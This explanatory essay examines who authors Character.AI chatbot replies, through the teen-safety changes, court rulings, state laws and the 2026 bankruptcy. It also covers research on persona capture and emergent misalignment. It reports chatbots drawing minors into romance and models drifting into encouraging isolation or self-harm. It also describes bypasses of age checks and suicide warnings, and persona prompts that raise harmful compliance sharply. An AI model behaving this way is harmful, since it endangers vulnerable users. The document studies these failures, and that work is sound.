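If the change worked as the company intended, a character's definition does not fully determine how romantic the character is. The company partly controlled the level of romance across the whole catalogue and could have reduced it for children earlier, at least to the extent that its older models allowed.

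The company can restrict romance without having written all of it, just as a film distributor can cut a love scene for a younger audience. A filter that blocks a reply works in much the same way. A retrained model, however, composes a different scene. This makes the company look more like an author than a distributor, although the scene still uses the creator's character.

Character.AI changed its model, filters and selection of characters within a few months, and it has not published rates of romantic replies before and after. So outsiders can't tell how much each change affected those rates. The company could find out by sending the same messages to the same hundred characters from adult and teenage accounts, with the filters on and then off.

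Some evidence suggests that the changes fell short. Kentucky's complaint cites several reports from 2025 of problems that it says effective controls should have prevented. A minor made one of these reports on 8 June, but the version of the complaint filed in January 2026 blacks out what the minor reported, so it does not establish whether the under-18 model was at fault.

Other failures concerned supervision. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, which reported how long a teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they said. Journalists soon found that a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. A child could also easily avoid the under-18 model by opening a new account with a false birthdate, which gave access to the adult version. That workaround is not evidence of how well the under-18 model behaved.

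### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. It also began to introduce technology for estimating users' ages.

Unlike the separate model, this change removed the user's side of the conversation. Teenagers who cannot write freely to a character cannot declare love to it, confide in it for months or build up a history that makes later replies more romantic. If teenagers' messages had been the main source of the trouble, the remaining videos and stories should be fairly tame.

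Kentucky alleges that under-18s can choose two characters and a scenario in Stories, and that the resulting stories depict explicit and romantic relationships and violence. If this is accurate, the service can produce romance without a teenager having to coax a character into it message by message. The teenager still picks the characters and the scenario, and Kentucky does not say in its complaint how often such stories appear or whether the scenarios asked for romance. Reading a love story also differs from taking part in one, so the change to Stories may have reduced the danger of attachment even if the romance remained.

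The state also claims that children can still reach open-ended chat through widely known workarounds. According to the complaint, researchers working with *60 Minutes* logged in with a false age after the company announced its safety changes. When a suicide-help message appeared, they could click past it and keep chatting.

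## How have courts, states and legislators treated the authorship defence?

Character.AI has made the authorship defence mainly in statements to the press. In Garcia's suit, the company's lawyers instead relied on free speech and asked the court not to decide who is speaking when a character replies. The judge let most of the case go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle before trial. States and legislators have looked for rules that bind the company regardless of who wrote the character.

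### The free-speech motion

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit on 24 January 2025, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Such a motion argues that the plaintiff should lose even if all her factual allegations are true. The company relied mainly on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argued that the whole suit targeted expressive content and would violate users' right to receive it, according to Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025). It also argued that product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, does not cover a service or intangible ideas.

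O'Shea, who campaigns against constitutional rights for companies, writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights* that the motion compared the suit to earlier ones over music, television and games whose audiences had harmed themselves or others. Two of these cases, both of which the plaintiffs lost, appear in the judge's order. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a murdered Texas state trooper blamed a Tupac Shakur album that the killer had listened to. In *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a mother blamed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide.

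A song is not very similar to a Character.AI character, because a person wrote the song's words in advance and every listener hears the same ones. Dungeons & Dragons is closer, since its players improvise a story that the publisher never sees. But the publisher sells a rulebook, and a human game master decides what the other characters say. Character.AI supplies both something like the rulebook and the model that acts as game master.

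In its motion, which O'Shea quotes at length, the company argued that the public has a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so the judge "need not wrestle with the novel questions of who should be deemed the speaker". It did not tell the court that users were the real speakers. Calvert points out that this argument let the court avoid asking whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking.

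This was a sensible defence, but an odd one given what the company had told the press. In October 2024 it told Roose that a user had created Daenerys, and three months later its lawyers argued that nobody needed to know who was speaking. The two positions are compatible, but a company confident that its users were the authors might have been expected to tell the judge so.

Garcia's lawyers replied that the First Amendment protects only human expression, and that a language model generates words without meaning anything by them. They cited a 1983 appeal ruling about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and did not want to buy a business licence. The judges declined to hear a claim about the cat's free speech because he was not a person. The company answered that the passage was a humorous footnote and did not concern listeners' rights (Bomboy,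 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

Three advocacy groups (Encode AI, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance) supported Garcia with a brief that described language models as elaborate autocomplete. They argued that a model completes "Today, I walked my" with "dog" rather than "iguana" because "dog" is more common in that sentence, not because the model understands what a walk is. This is a fair account of how a model picks words, but it leaves out the people who trained the model, who may have had clear intentions about the kind of conversation it should produce.

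Showing that its staff deliberately shaped how characters talk would help Character.AI argue that the replies are human expression, but make it harder to argue that users are responsible for them. The company could try to avoid this conflict by pointing to the character's creator, who also made expressive choices. The motion referred to users' right to "engage in" speech as well as receive it, but relied mainly on listeners' rights.

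### What Judge Conway decided

In the background section of her order of 20 May 2025, Senior Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's complaint. She wrote that "custom Characters rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data", although users' inputs influence them. This summary of the complaint is the order's clearest sentence about authorship, and it favours Garcia. Conway also wrote that the influence of user personas on a chat is "uncertain", and that the same goes for custom characters.

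Conway accepted part of the company's free speech argument. A business can sometimes defend its customers' rights in court. For example, the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law against selling beer to young men. Character Technologies could therefore rely on its users' right to receive speech, if the characters' replies were speech.

Conway was not persuaded that a language model's output was speech. The lawyers had compared characters with video games and social media without explaining which features they shared, and in her view they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and social media sites' choices about which posts to carry because those choices are expressive. Conway wanted a similar explanation of why a language model's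 output counts as speech.

Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about how social media sites moderate posts. Barrett asked whether a platform that just tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made a human choice to reject any particular message. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this example than to a rule its staff had written. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence.

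Conway's test depends on whether a human being chose the message. A creator who writes a jealous princess has made an expressive choice, even if the model words her lines. Conway's order does not consider this possibility, so it leaves open whether a detailed definition could make a character's replies its creator's speech.

### Defects in the app and ideas expressed in it

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products, but some have treated the thing that delivers them as a product. She relied on a Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court accepted that the app was a product because the claim did not depend on any idea expressed in it.

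Garcia's complaint made allegations about both content and design. The content allegations concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, offer a way to report problems or let users exclude indecent content, and that its characters had human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

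Who wrote Daenerys makes no difference to most of the design complaints. An app's failure to check a 14-year-old's age is the same whether a stranger, an employee or the boy himself wrote the character. Conway cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr that drew the same distinction between users' messages and the company's design choices, although the court never adopted that recommendation.

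Her distinction is much harder to apply to the model itself. She listed mannerisms such as stuttering and writing "Uhm" as design, but these are words in a character's reply. If a trained habit of stuttering is a design choice, a trained habit of answering affection with romance could be one too. The company could object that this would turn any author's style into a product defect, an argument the order leaves for later.

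Conway then wrote that the harmful chats were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is rather too broad, because although an age check might have kept Setzer off the app, the lack of one also made his harmless chats possible. To connect a defect with his death, Garcia would still have had to show how the characters' replies affected him.

Conway also allowed the negligence claim to proceed, holding that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty because the company released something that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. Under this reasoning, the company could owe a duty even if it had not written the character, because it could still control the risk.

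The claims against Google concerned a company even further removed from the user who wrote the character. Garcia alleged that the model was built with Google's technology, and Conway accepted that this could make Google liable as a component maker. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner. If a trial had confirmed it, a fault affecting every character would have been traced to Google, which neither ran the app nor wrote Daenerys.

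Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer rather than at his mother.

### Objections to the speech ruling

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued that a higher court should hear an appeal immediately because early rulings on a new technology influence later ones and delay would discourage lawful expression. In its summary of the case, FIRE adds that AI output deserves the same protection as expression people create with any other tool.

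Comparing a chatbot to a tool supports protecting its output, but does not identify the speaker. A novelist who uses a word processor is obviously the author. When the Daenerys chatbot tells Setzer to stay faithful, the people using the tool could include the staff who trained the model, the stranger who wrote the character and Setzer himself. Listeners might have the same right to hear the words no matter who is speaking, but who is speaking matters a great deal for blame.

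The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a more specific criticism in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). It argued that Conway had misapplied Barrett's opinion, which concerned platforms that remove or recommend other people's posts. It said that a character's replies are not other people's posts, and that the company was defending its users' right to receive them rather than an editor's right to choose. It added that users' influence on the replies does not matter, because the Supreme Court has compared interactive video games with choose-your-own-adventure books and protected both.

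This is a good objection to the way Conway used Barrett's example. But it weakens the authorship defence, because it depends on a chatbot's words being "produced anew" by an AI application that people designed. A company that uses this argument to win on free speech will find it harder to argue afterwards that it merely hosts what its users write.

Garcia's lawyers defended the ruling in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), saying Conway had reached the core issue of whether the model is a defective product whose harm to young people was foreseeable. This does not really answer the point about listeners' rights. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, offers a better reply in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She says output can be speech and still lack constitutional protection,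 and notes that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

Her point also weakens O'Shea's view that the case would have been over if the replies counted as speech. The company would have been in a much stronger position, but Garcia could still have argued that particular replies were unprotected. She could also have pursued complaints such as the missing age check, which do not depend on the replies' wording.

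Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits and suggested that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. Because the parties later settled, the order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may find useful but do not have to follow.

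### Section 230 and the person who develops a reply

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the US law that best fits the authorship defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can usually sue the user but not the forum.

The protection does not cover the service's own content. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information is a provider of it, so a user and a company can both be responsible for the same text. A company therefore cannot claim the protection just by showing that a user contributed, because the company may have contributed too.

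Courts have had to decide how much a website must contribute to content to be responsible for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a flatmate-matching website that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped to develop this allegedly discriminatory content because it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site was not responsible for what people typed in an open comments box.

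Most of the boxes on Character.AI's form are open-ended. Suppose Orla's creator writes in the character's public description that a real neighbour is a thief. Section 230 would probably protect the company from the neighbour's suit, because it stored and displayed the sentence but did not write it.

Now suppose the description mentions only a lighthouse, and the model generates a chat message in which Orla accuses the neighbour. The accusation came only from the model. The company trained or chose that model and ran it, so it would be very difficult to call the accusation somebody else's information. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases. No court has ruled on these examples.

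| Words at issue | Where they came from | Probable position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation in Orla's public description | Creator | Company protected |
| Reply that repeats an accusation from the hidden definition | Creator, then the model | Disputed |
| Reply with a new accusation | Model | Company not protected |
| Reply that the user rewrote to add an accusation | User | Company protected for the added words |
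| Description of a character that an employee made | Company | Company not protected |

The authorship defence is strongest in the second row. The company could argue that the model is a neutral tool that merely passed on the creator's accusation, as a search engine displays an extract from a web page. The neighbour could answer that the model itself brought up the accusation and reworded it. Much would depend on how closely the reply followed the definition.

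A request from the person chatting raises a similar problem. If a user asks Orla to insult him, he requested the cruelty even though the model generated the wording. The case for treating the company as a developer is much stronger if he only says that he is lonely and Orla mocks him. Many of the chats in the lawsuits probably fall between these two examples, which is one reason the full logs matter.

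Character.AI does not seem to have tested the authorship defence in court. Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* reports that the company's motion in Garcia's case did not explicitly cite Section 230, and Conway did not discuss the law. Bloomberg Government also reported that nobody had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. Lawyers often save an argument for later or leave out one that might annoy a judge, so the omission is not an admission. But Section 230 would have required the company to show that the harmful words came from someone else, while its First Amendment argument did not.

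A service that hosts other people's posts can still face claims about its own conduct. In October 2023, a California court handling suits against social media companies let a negligence claim proceed, although the companies had argued that Section 230 barred it. The court rejected the plaintiffs' product liability claims, as its later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records. Character.AI would start from a weaker position than those companies because its model writes the replies.

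### Kentucky's answer to Section 230

The Kentucky Attorney General argued that Section 230 should not apply before the company had raised it, giving two reasons in paragraph 50 of the complaint filed on 8 January 2026. The first is that the suit concerns the company's own decisions in designing, launching and marketing the service, including what it told the public about safety. The second is that the chats are the company's content in any case, because its model produces them and they do not come from "a user's independent expression".

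The argument about marketing does not depend on who wrote the chats. If the company promised parents a safe service and knew that it was not, the company made that promise itself, even if users had written every word of the chats. The state would still have to prove what the company knew and that its statements were misleading.

Kentucky claims more than it needs to in its argument about content. It says the defendants have "full control" over the model's structure, training and filters. That may be true of the model, but ten paragraphs later in the same complaint, Kentucky explains that the software predicts what a persona would say next from its definition and the chat history. Users write part of both. Kentucky would have a stronger argument if it relied on the statute's words "in whole or in part" and accepted that users contributed.

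To support its reading, the complaint cites a *Harvard Law Review* article concluding that Section 230 "likely does not protect" content produced by generative AI, because the technology helps to develop that content. The article's caution is fair, since the question is untested. The complaint also argues that a Section 230 defence, even if available, would not justify moving the case from Kentucky's courts to federal court.

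Kentucky has sued the company, and Shazeer and De Freitas personally, under state consumer-protection law. It quotes an interview in which Shazeer called the work an experimental science and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The state uses the interview to argue that the founders released the product without knowing what it would do to people, which is an objection to the release rather than to any one character. A defender could instead cite the interview to support the idea that users decide what characters become.

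### Pennsylvania's licensing claim

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, instead alleges unlicensed medical practice in its suit over Emilie, the character who claimed to be a psychiatrist. Licensing rules govern who may offer a professional service, generally regardless of who wrote the words. A clinic that hired an actor to see patients as a doctor could not excuse itself by showing that a freelance writer had supplied the actor's lines.

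The creator's two-sentence description of Emilie matters much less on this theory. The company ran the service that offered a "psychiatrist" to a member of the public, and its model generated the discussion of an assessment and what CBS News calls a "fake Pennsylvania license number". The state also does not have to show that a reply caused someone's death, which was one of the hardest parts of Garcia's case.

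But authorship can still become an issue. A character is not a person who can hold a licence, so Pennsylvania has to attribute the supposed practice of medicine to the company. The company can reply that a user chose to present Emilie as a doctor, that its own notices told people to treat her words as fiction, and that an actor who plays a doctor on television is not practising medicine. But an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them. It seems more useful here to ask whether a fictional consultation becomes real when the patient describes real symptoms than to ask who wrote the character's description.

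The approach is also narrow. It could work against characters that pose as doctors, and perhaps as lawyers or therapists, but it would not apply to a Daenerys character that demands loyalty from a teenager, because that role requires no licence.

### Laws that place duties on the operator

Legislators can avoid the question of authorship by making the company responsible for certain precautions. California did this in October 2025 by enacting SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. That definition fits Character.AI and contains no exception for chatbots that users wrote.

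As enacted, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

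These duties quite closely match what was missing from Setzer's chats in February 2024, when the company's suicide-hotline pop-ups were not active. If the law had been in force then, his mother could have relied on the absence of a procedure without showing where Daenerys's lines came from, though she would still have had to connect the violation with an injury.

SB 243 regulates how a service handles a crisis more than the months of romantic attachment that may come before it. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop chatbots from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A character could declare its love, object to other girlfriends and beg a child not to leave without breaking that rule.

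California's AB 316, also from 2025, forbids defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system to argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Character.AI could not defend itself in a California court by blaming an independent decision of the model, but the law does not directly address the authorship defence.

AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The company's lawyer could therefore tell a jury that a stranger wrote a cruel character or that the plaintiff rewrote its replies. But the company could not defend itself by arguing that the model wrote a line on its own, without the user or the company.

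New York's AI companion law, in effect since November 2025, also puts the duties on the operator, who must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not communicating with a human. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that more chatbot safety laws, in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut, are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

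Laws of this kind require the company to take precautions even when users write the characters. They don't settle who is to blame when an operator follows the rules and someone is hurt anyway.

### The January 2026 settlements

In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits, including Garcia's, by families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. The agreements came before a jury heard evidence about the characters' definitions, the model's training or the replies that Setzer had supposedly edited. The suits produced no ruling on whether the users or the company had written the harmful replies.

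The settlement was not an admission of fault, and it did not vindicate the authorship defence. Companies settle cases they might have won because trials are expensive and unpredictable, and this one would have put a grieving mother in front of a jury. But a company convinced that the authorship defence would defeat every claim would have had less reason to settle. The settlement ended the litigation for the families and left later plaintiffs with a preliminary order but no findings of fact.

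In December 2026, CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that the company still faced private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

### Bankruptcy and the pending suits

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed the unredacted version of its complaint. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. According to CNA, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

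A bankruptcy filing ordinarily pauses lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims would have to wait, ask the bankruptcy judge for permission to continue, or seek a share of whatever money is left. The pause does not automatically cover other defendants, such as Google or the two founders.

States are in a better position because the pause does not apply to a government's action to enforce its police or regulatory power. According to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 11 U.S.C. · Chapter 3*, this exception is meant to protect public health and safety rather than a state's financial interests. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can argue that their suits qualify because they want to stop conduct they consider dangerous. The exception would not let them collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy, so an order to change the service may be more useful to them than a fine.

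The terms of the sale could matter even more to the families. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, a buyer may be able to run the same characters on the same models without being liable for messages the characters sent to children before the sale. People with claims from before the sale would have to seek payment from the proceeds.

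Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees before the bankruptcy and offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, which cites Reuters, reports that the judge let the sale process proceed but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court could consider the releases separately later.

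### The sale of the platform

The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform. Octave Fund I wholly controls the buyer, according to Exame, and $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Disney won its licence. The proposed contract would give the buyer both the text users wrote for their characters and the model weights that generate dialogue from it.

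A coalition of 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, had already objected, mainly to the sale of private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to people registered as minors. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said AI characters in some of these chats "drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations". His wording presents the characters, and so the company that runs them, as initiating the conversations, but this is an official's accusation and no court has made such a finding.

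According to Athrappully (2026) in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, the coalition also argued that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. Smirks and Pangs did not write Daenerys, train the old models or design the app, so it could disclaim authorship of nearly everything it was buying. Operator duties are useful here because they bind whoever runs the platform, so they would still apply to the company.

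According to Qazinform, the attorneys general claim that the company gave potential buyers information about safety failures and legal liabilities that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or its users. If so, that information might help establish how much the company knew about how its models behaved.

The chats are also evidence, because they could show which replies a child edited and which a model composed unprompted. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* to keep under-18s' accounts out of the sale. That protects children's privacy, but lawyers in the remaining cases will want someone to preserve the records under court supervision, whoever owns the platform.

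The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month. On 3 December, the attorneys general and a watchdog responsible for assessing how the sales would affect consumers' data asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The judge had not approved either sale by then.

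## When a persona takes over a model, where does the harmful disposition reside?

Many language models can slip into a personality their developers did not intend, so AI researchers have studied a more general version of the authorship question that the lawsuits left open. Some have also examined the models' internal calculations, which a chat transcript does not show. The experiments suggest that a harmful reply usually requires both a model that can readily produce it and text that brings it out, though the amount of text needed varies enormously.

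### What is a disposition?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. A full description of a disposition includes a trigger (a fall) and a result (breaking). Some philosophers explain minds in terms of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a theory on which wanting something is having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. But a glass has dispositions without having a mind, so a language model can also have them without having a mind.

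The claim that "Character.AI's model is harmful" is hard to test because it doesn't specify what triggers the harm. A testable claim would be that when a teenager mentions suicide to a character defined as a kind friend, the model encourages the idea in 5 per cent of its replies (an invented figure). *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar measure. It scores how strongly a reply expresses a persona, from 0 to 1, and averages the score over the replies the model might give. The average depends on the model's weights, the instructions requesting the persona and the situation in which the persona could appear.

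Persona capture is a state in which an assigned or emerging persona governs a model's replies in place of its default character, and the model's usual limits weaken. On Character.AI, a persona is supposed to govern the replies, because users choose a character to talk to, such as a pirate. The danger is that weakened limits could let the pirate go beyond swearing, which suits the role, and agree that a child should die.

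A harmful disposition could plausibly reside in three places. One is the weights, which must give a harmful reply some probability before it can appear. But the same weights also produce the model's kind replies. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses the related problem of what in a language model could count as a mind, and reports the objection that a model behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits all of its behaviour.

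Another answer is that the disposition resides in the persona's written definition. If changing the definition from cruel to kind makes the replies kind too, the cruelty seems to come from the definition. However, a definition has no effect until a model processes it, and a different model may respond to it differently.

The third answer is that the disposition resides in the combination of text and weights, just as a key's power to open a door depends on both the key and the lock. This is the most accurate answer for most chats but also the least informative, because it applies equally to a model that produces cruel replies after a single word and to one that needs three pages of instructions.

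### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is an influential statement of the idea that a model has no single character of its own. The paper starts from the fact that a language model continues text. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would say. But the model may begin to play a rejected lover if the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, a familiar plot in the novels and screenplays it was trained on.

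They compare the model to an improvising actor because it does not settle on a complete role in advance. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. After some questions, the player gives up and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it never had one in mind. Similarly, when a model plays Orla the lighthouse keeper, whether she is jealous remains open until something in the chat calls for an answer.

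On this account, the opening description only starts the role, and the conversation can extend or overwrite it. A user can therefore draw the model, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the underlying model.

The paper's account is about base models, which have had no post-training, so it cannot simply be carried over to Character.AI's models, which have. The paper says that the effect of further training on its account is unclear, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. If the account did apply, it would seem to help the authorship defence, since a model with no voice of its own must get its cruelty from somewhere else.

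The paper also suggests regenerating a model's reply to test whether the model is making something up. Invented answers vary widely, while a fact stored in the model's weights comes back much the same each time. The test could be extended to text in a character's definition. If Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist, gave a new licence number with each regeneration, the model was probably inventing it. If she always gave the same one, her creator may have typed it in.

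### Looking for personas inside a model

When a model reads text, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every message. Researchers can record the activations while a model writes flattering replies and again while it writes blunt ones, then calculate the difference, which they call a direction. Adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, is called steering. If adding this direction during a new chat makes the model more flattering, that is evidence that the direction helps cause flattery.

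In their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues found directions of this kind for several traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They started from written descriptions of the traits. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) summarise the finding that training data, instructions and examples in the chat can all push a model along the same directions. A company that trains a model to be cruel and a user who writes a cruel character may therefore be pushing the model along the same direction.

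*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examines how training can bring out a harmful persona. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o model on thousands of examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, and it gave malicious answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, for example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. This spread from bad advice in one field to general malice is called emergent misalignment.

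To find the cause, the team used a program that breaks activations down into 2.1 million simpler patterns, or features. They picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better.

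Training on about 120 examples of good code almost completely removed the malicious answers from a model that had learned to write insecure code. In another experiment, the toxic feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before the model's answers to the 44 questions showed any problem. The second result is relevant to a company that trains on its users' chats, but most of Wang and colleagues' bad examples were advice written by a model, so they do not show what training on romantic roleplay would do.

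Later research supports the view that models acquire villainous personas in pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four openly available, previously well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with the responsible features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause than a pattern found only after such fine-tuning.

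*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a competing explanation, that training on harmful data may damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct, as well as or instead of moving its default persona towards a villain. It proposes separating the two effects by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it plays other personas. If such damage contributes, the harm would come partly from a fault in the model and not only from a character it learned to play.

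### Which conversations draw a model away from its default?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to persona capture, using three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, a persona it acquired in post-training. The researchers told the models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. They then averaged the activations for each role and compared them with those of the default assistant.

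The roles differed most in how much they resembled an assistant, with figures such as reviewers and consultants at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers measured this difference with what they called the Assistant Axis. In Gemma, "romantic" was one of the five roles farthest from the assistant.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested were not told to play a character. They stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. Emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to move it away from the assistant persona.

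The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift is therefore more a response to each message than a process that builds on itself, though a user in distress tends to send many emotional messages in a row.

When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question, its distance from the assistant persona was moderately correlated with its likelihood of complying. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona made harm more likely, but whether harm occurred also depended on the text of the role.

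The same study is a good test of whether the weights or the text matter more. When asked harmful questions directly, the three models gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers added text that assigned a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent. The weights had not changed, so the added text caused the increase.

The researchers then kept the text and altered the calculations inside Qwen and Llama. They set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and moved the activations back whenever they fell below it, a method they call activation capping. In symbols,

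new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the activations, v is the axis and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis. If the model is at 6, it adds nothing. Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without reducing the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

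Changing only the text made a huge difference, and changing only the model made a large one. This is strong evidence, at least for these models and prompts, that the harmful disposition resides in the pairing of text and model.

Lu and colleagues describe individual cases of gradual drift. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and did not suggest talking to anyone else. In another, Llama approved when an increasingly attached user spoke of leaving the world behind. Nobody had given either model a romantic character to play. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, both models encouraged contact with other people. These examples resemble the Daenerys chats, but they do not show how often drift leads to harm, because there are only a few of them and the testers were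 imitating users who might get worrying replies.

An assigned persona can fade over a long chat. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these requests and moved back towards the ordinary model's behaviour. An emotional chat, however, can pull a model with no assigned persona away from its default. Character.AI's software keeps the character's definition in the context, but the model may not give it the same weight after 500 messages.

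None of these experiments examined the internals of a Character.AI model, so they do not establish what happened in its chats. Character.AI has used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family as one that Lu and colleagues studied. But Setzer used the company's own models, which were built to play characters and may never have had a strong assistant persona to drift away from. If so, the company could not have relied on such a persona to set limits when a chat became dangerous.

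### Can a model that plays anyone have a harmful disposition?

A defender of Character.AI could argue that cruelty is no more a property of the model than murder is a property of a typewriter, because the model can play a saint or a sadist depending on what users write.

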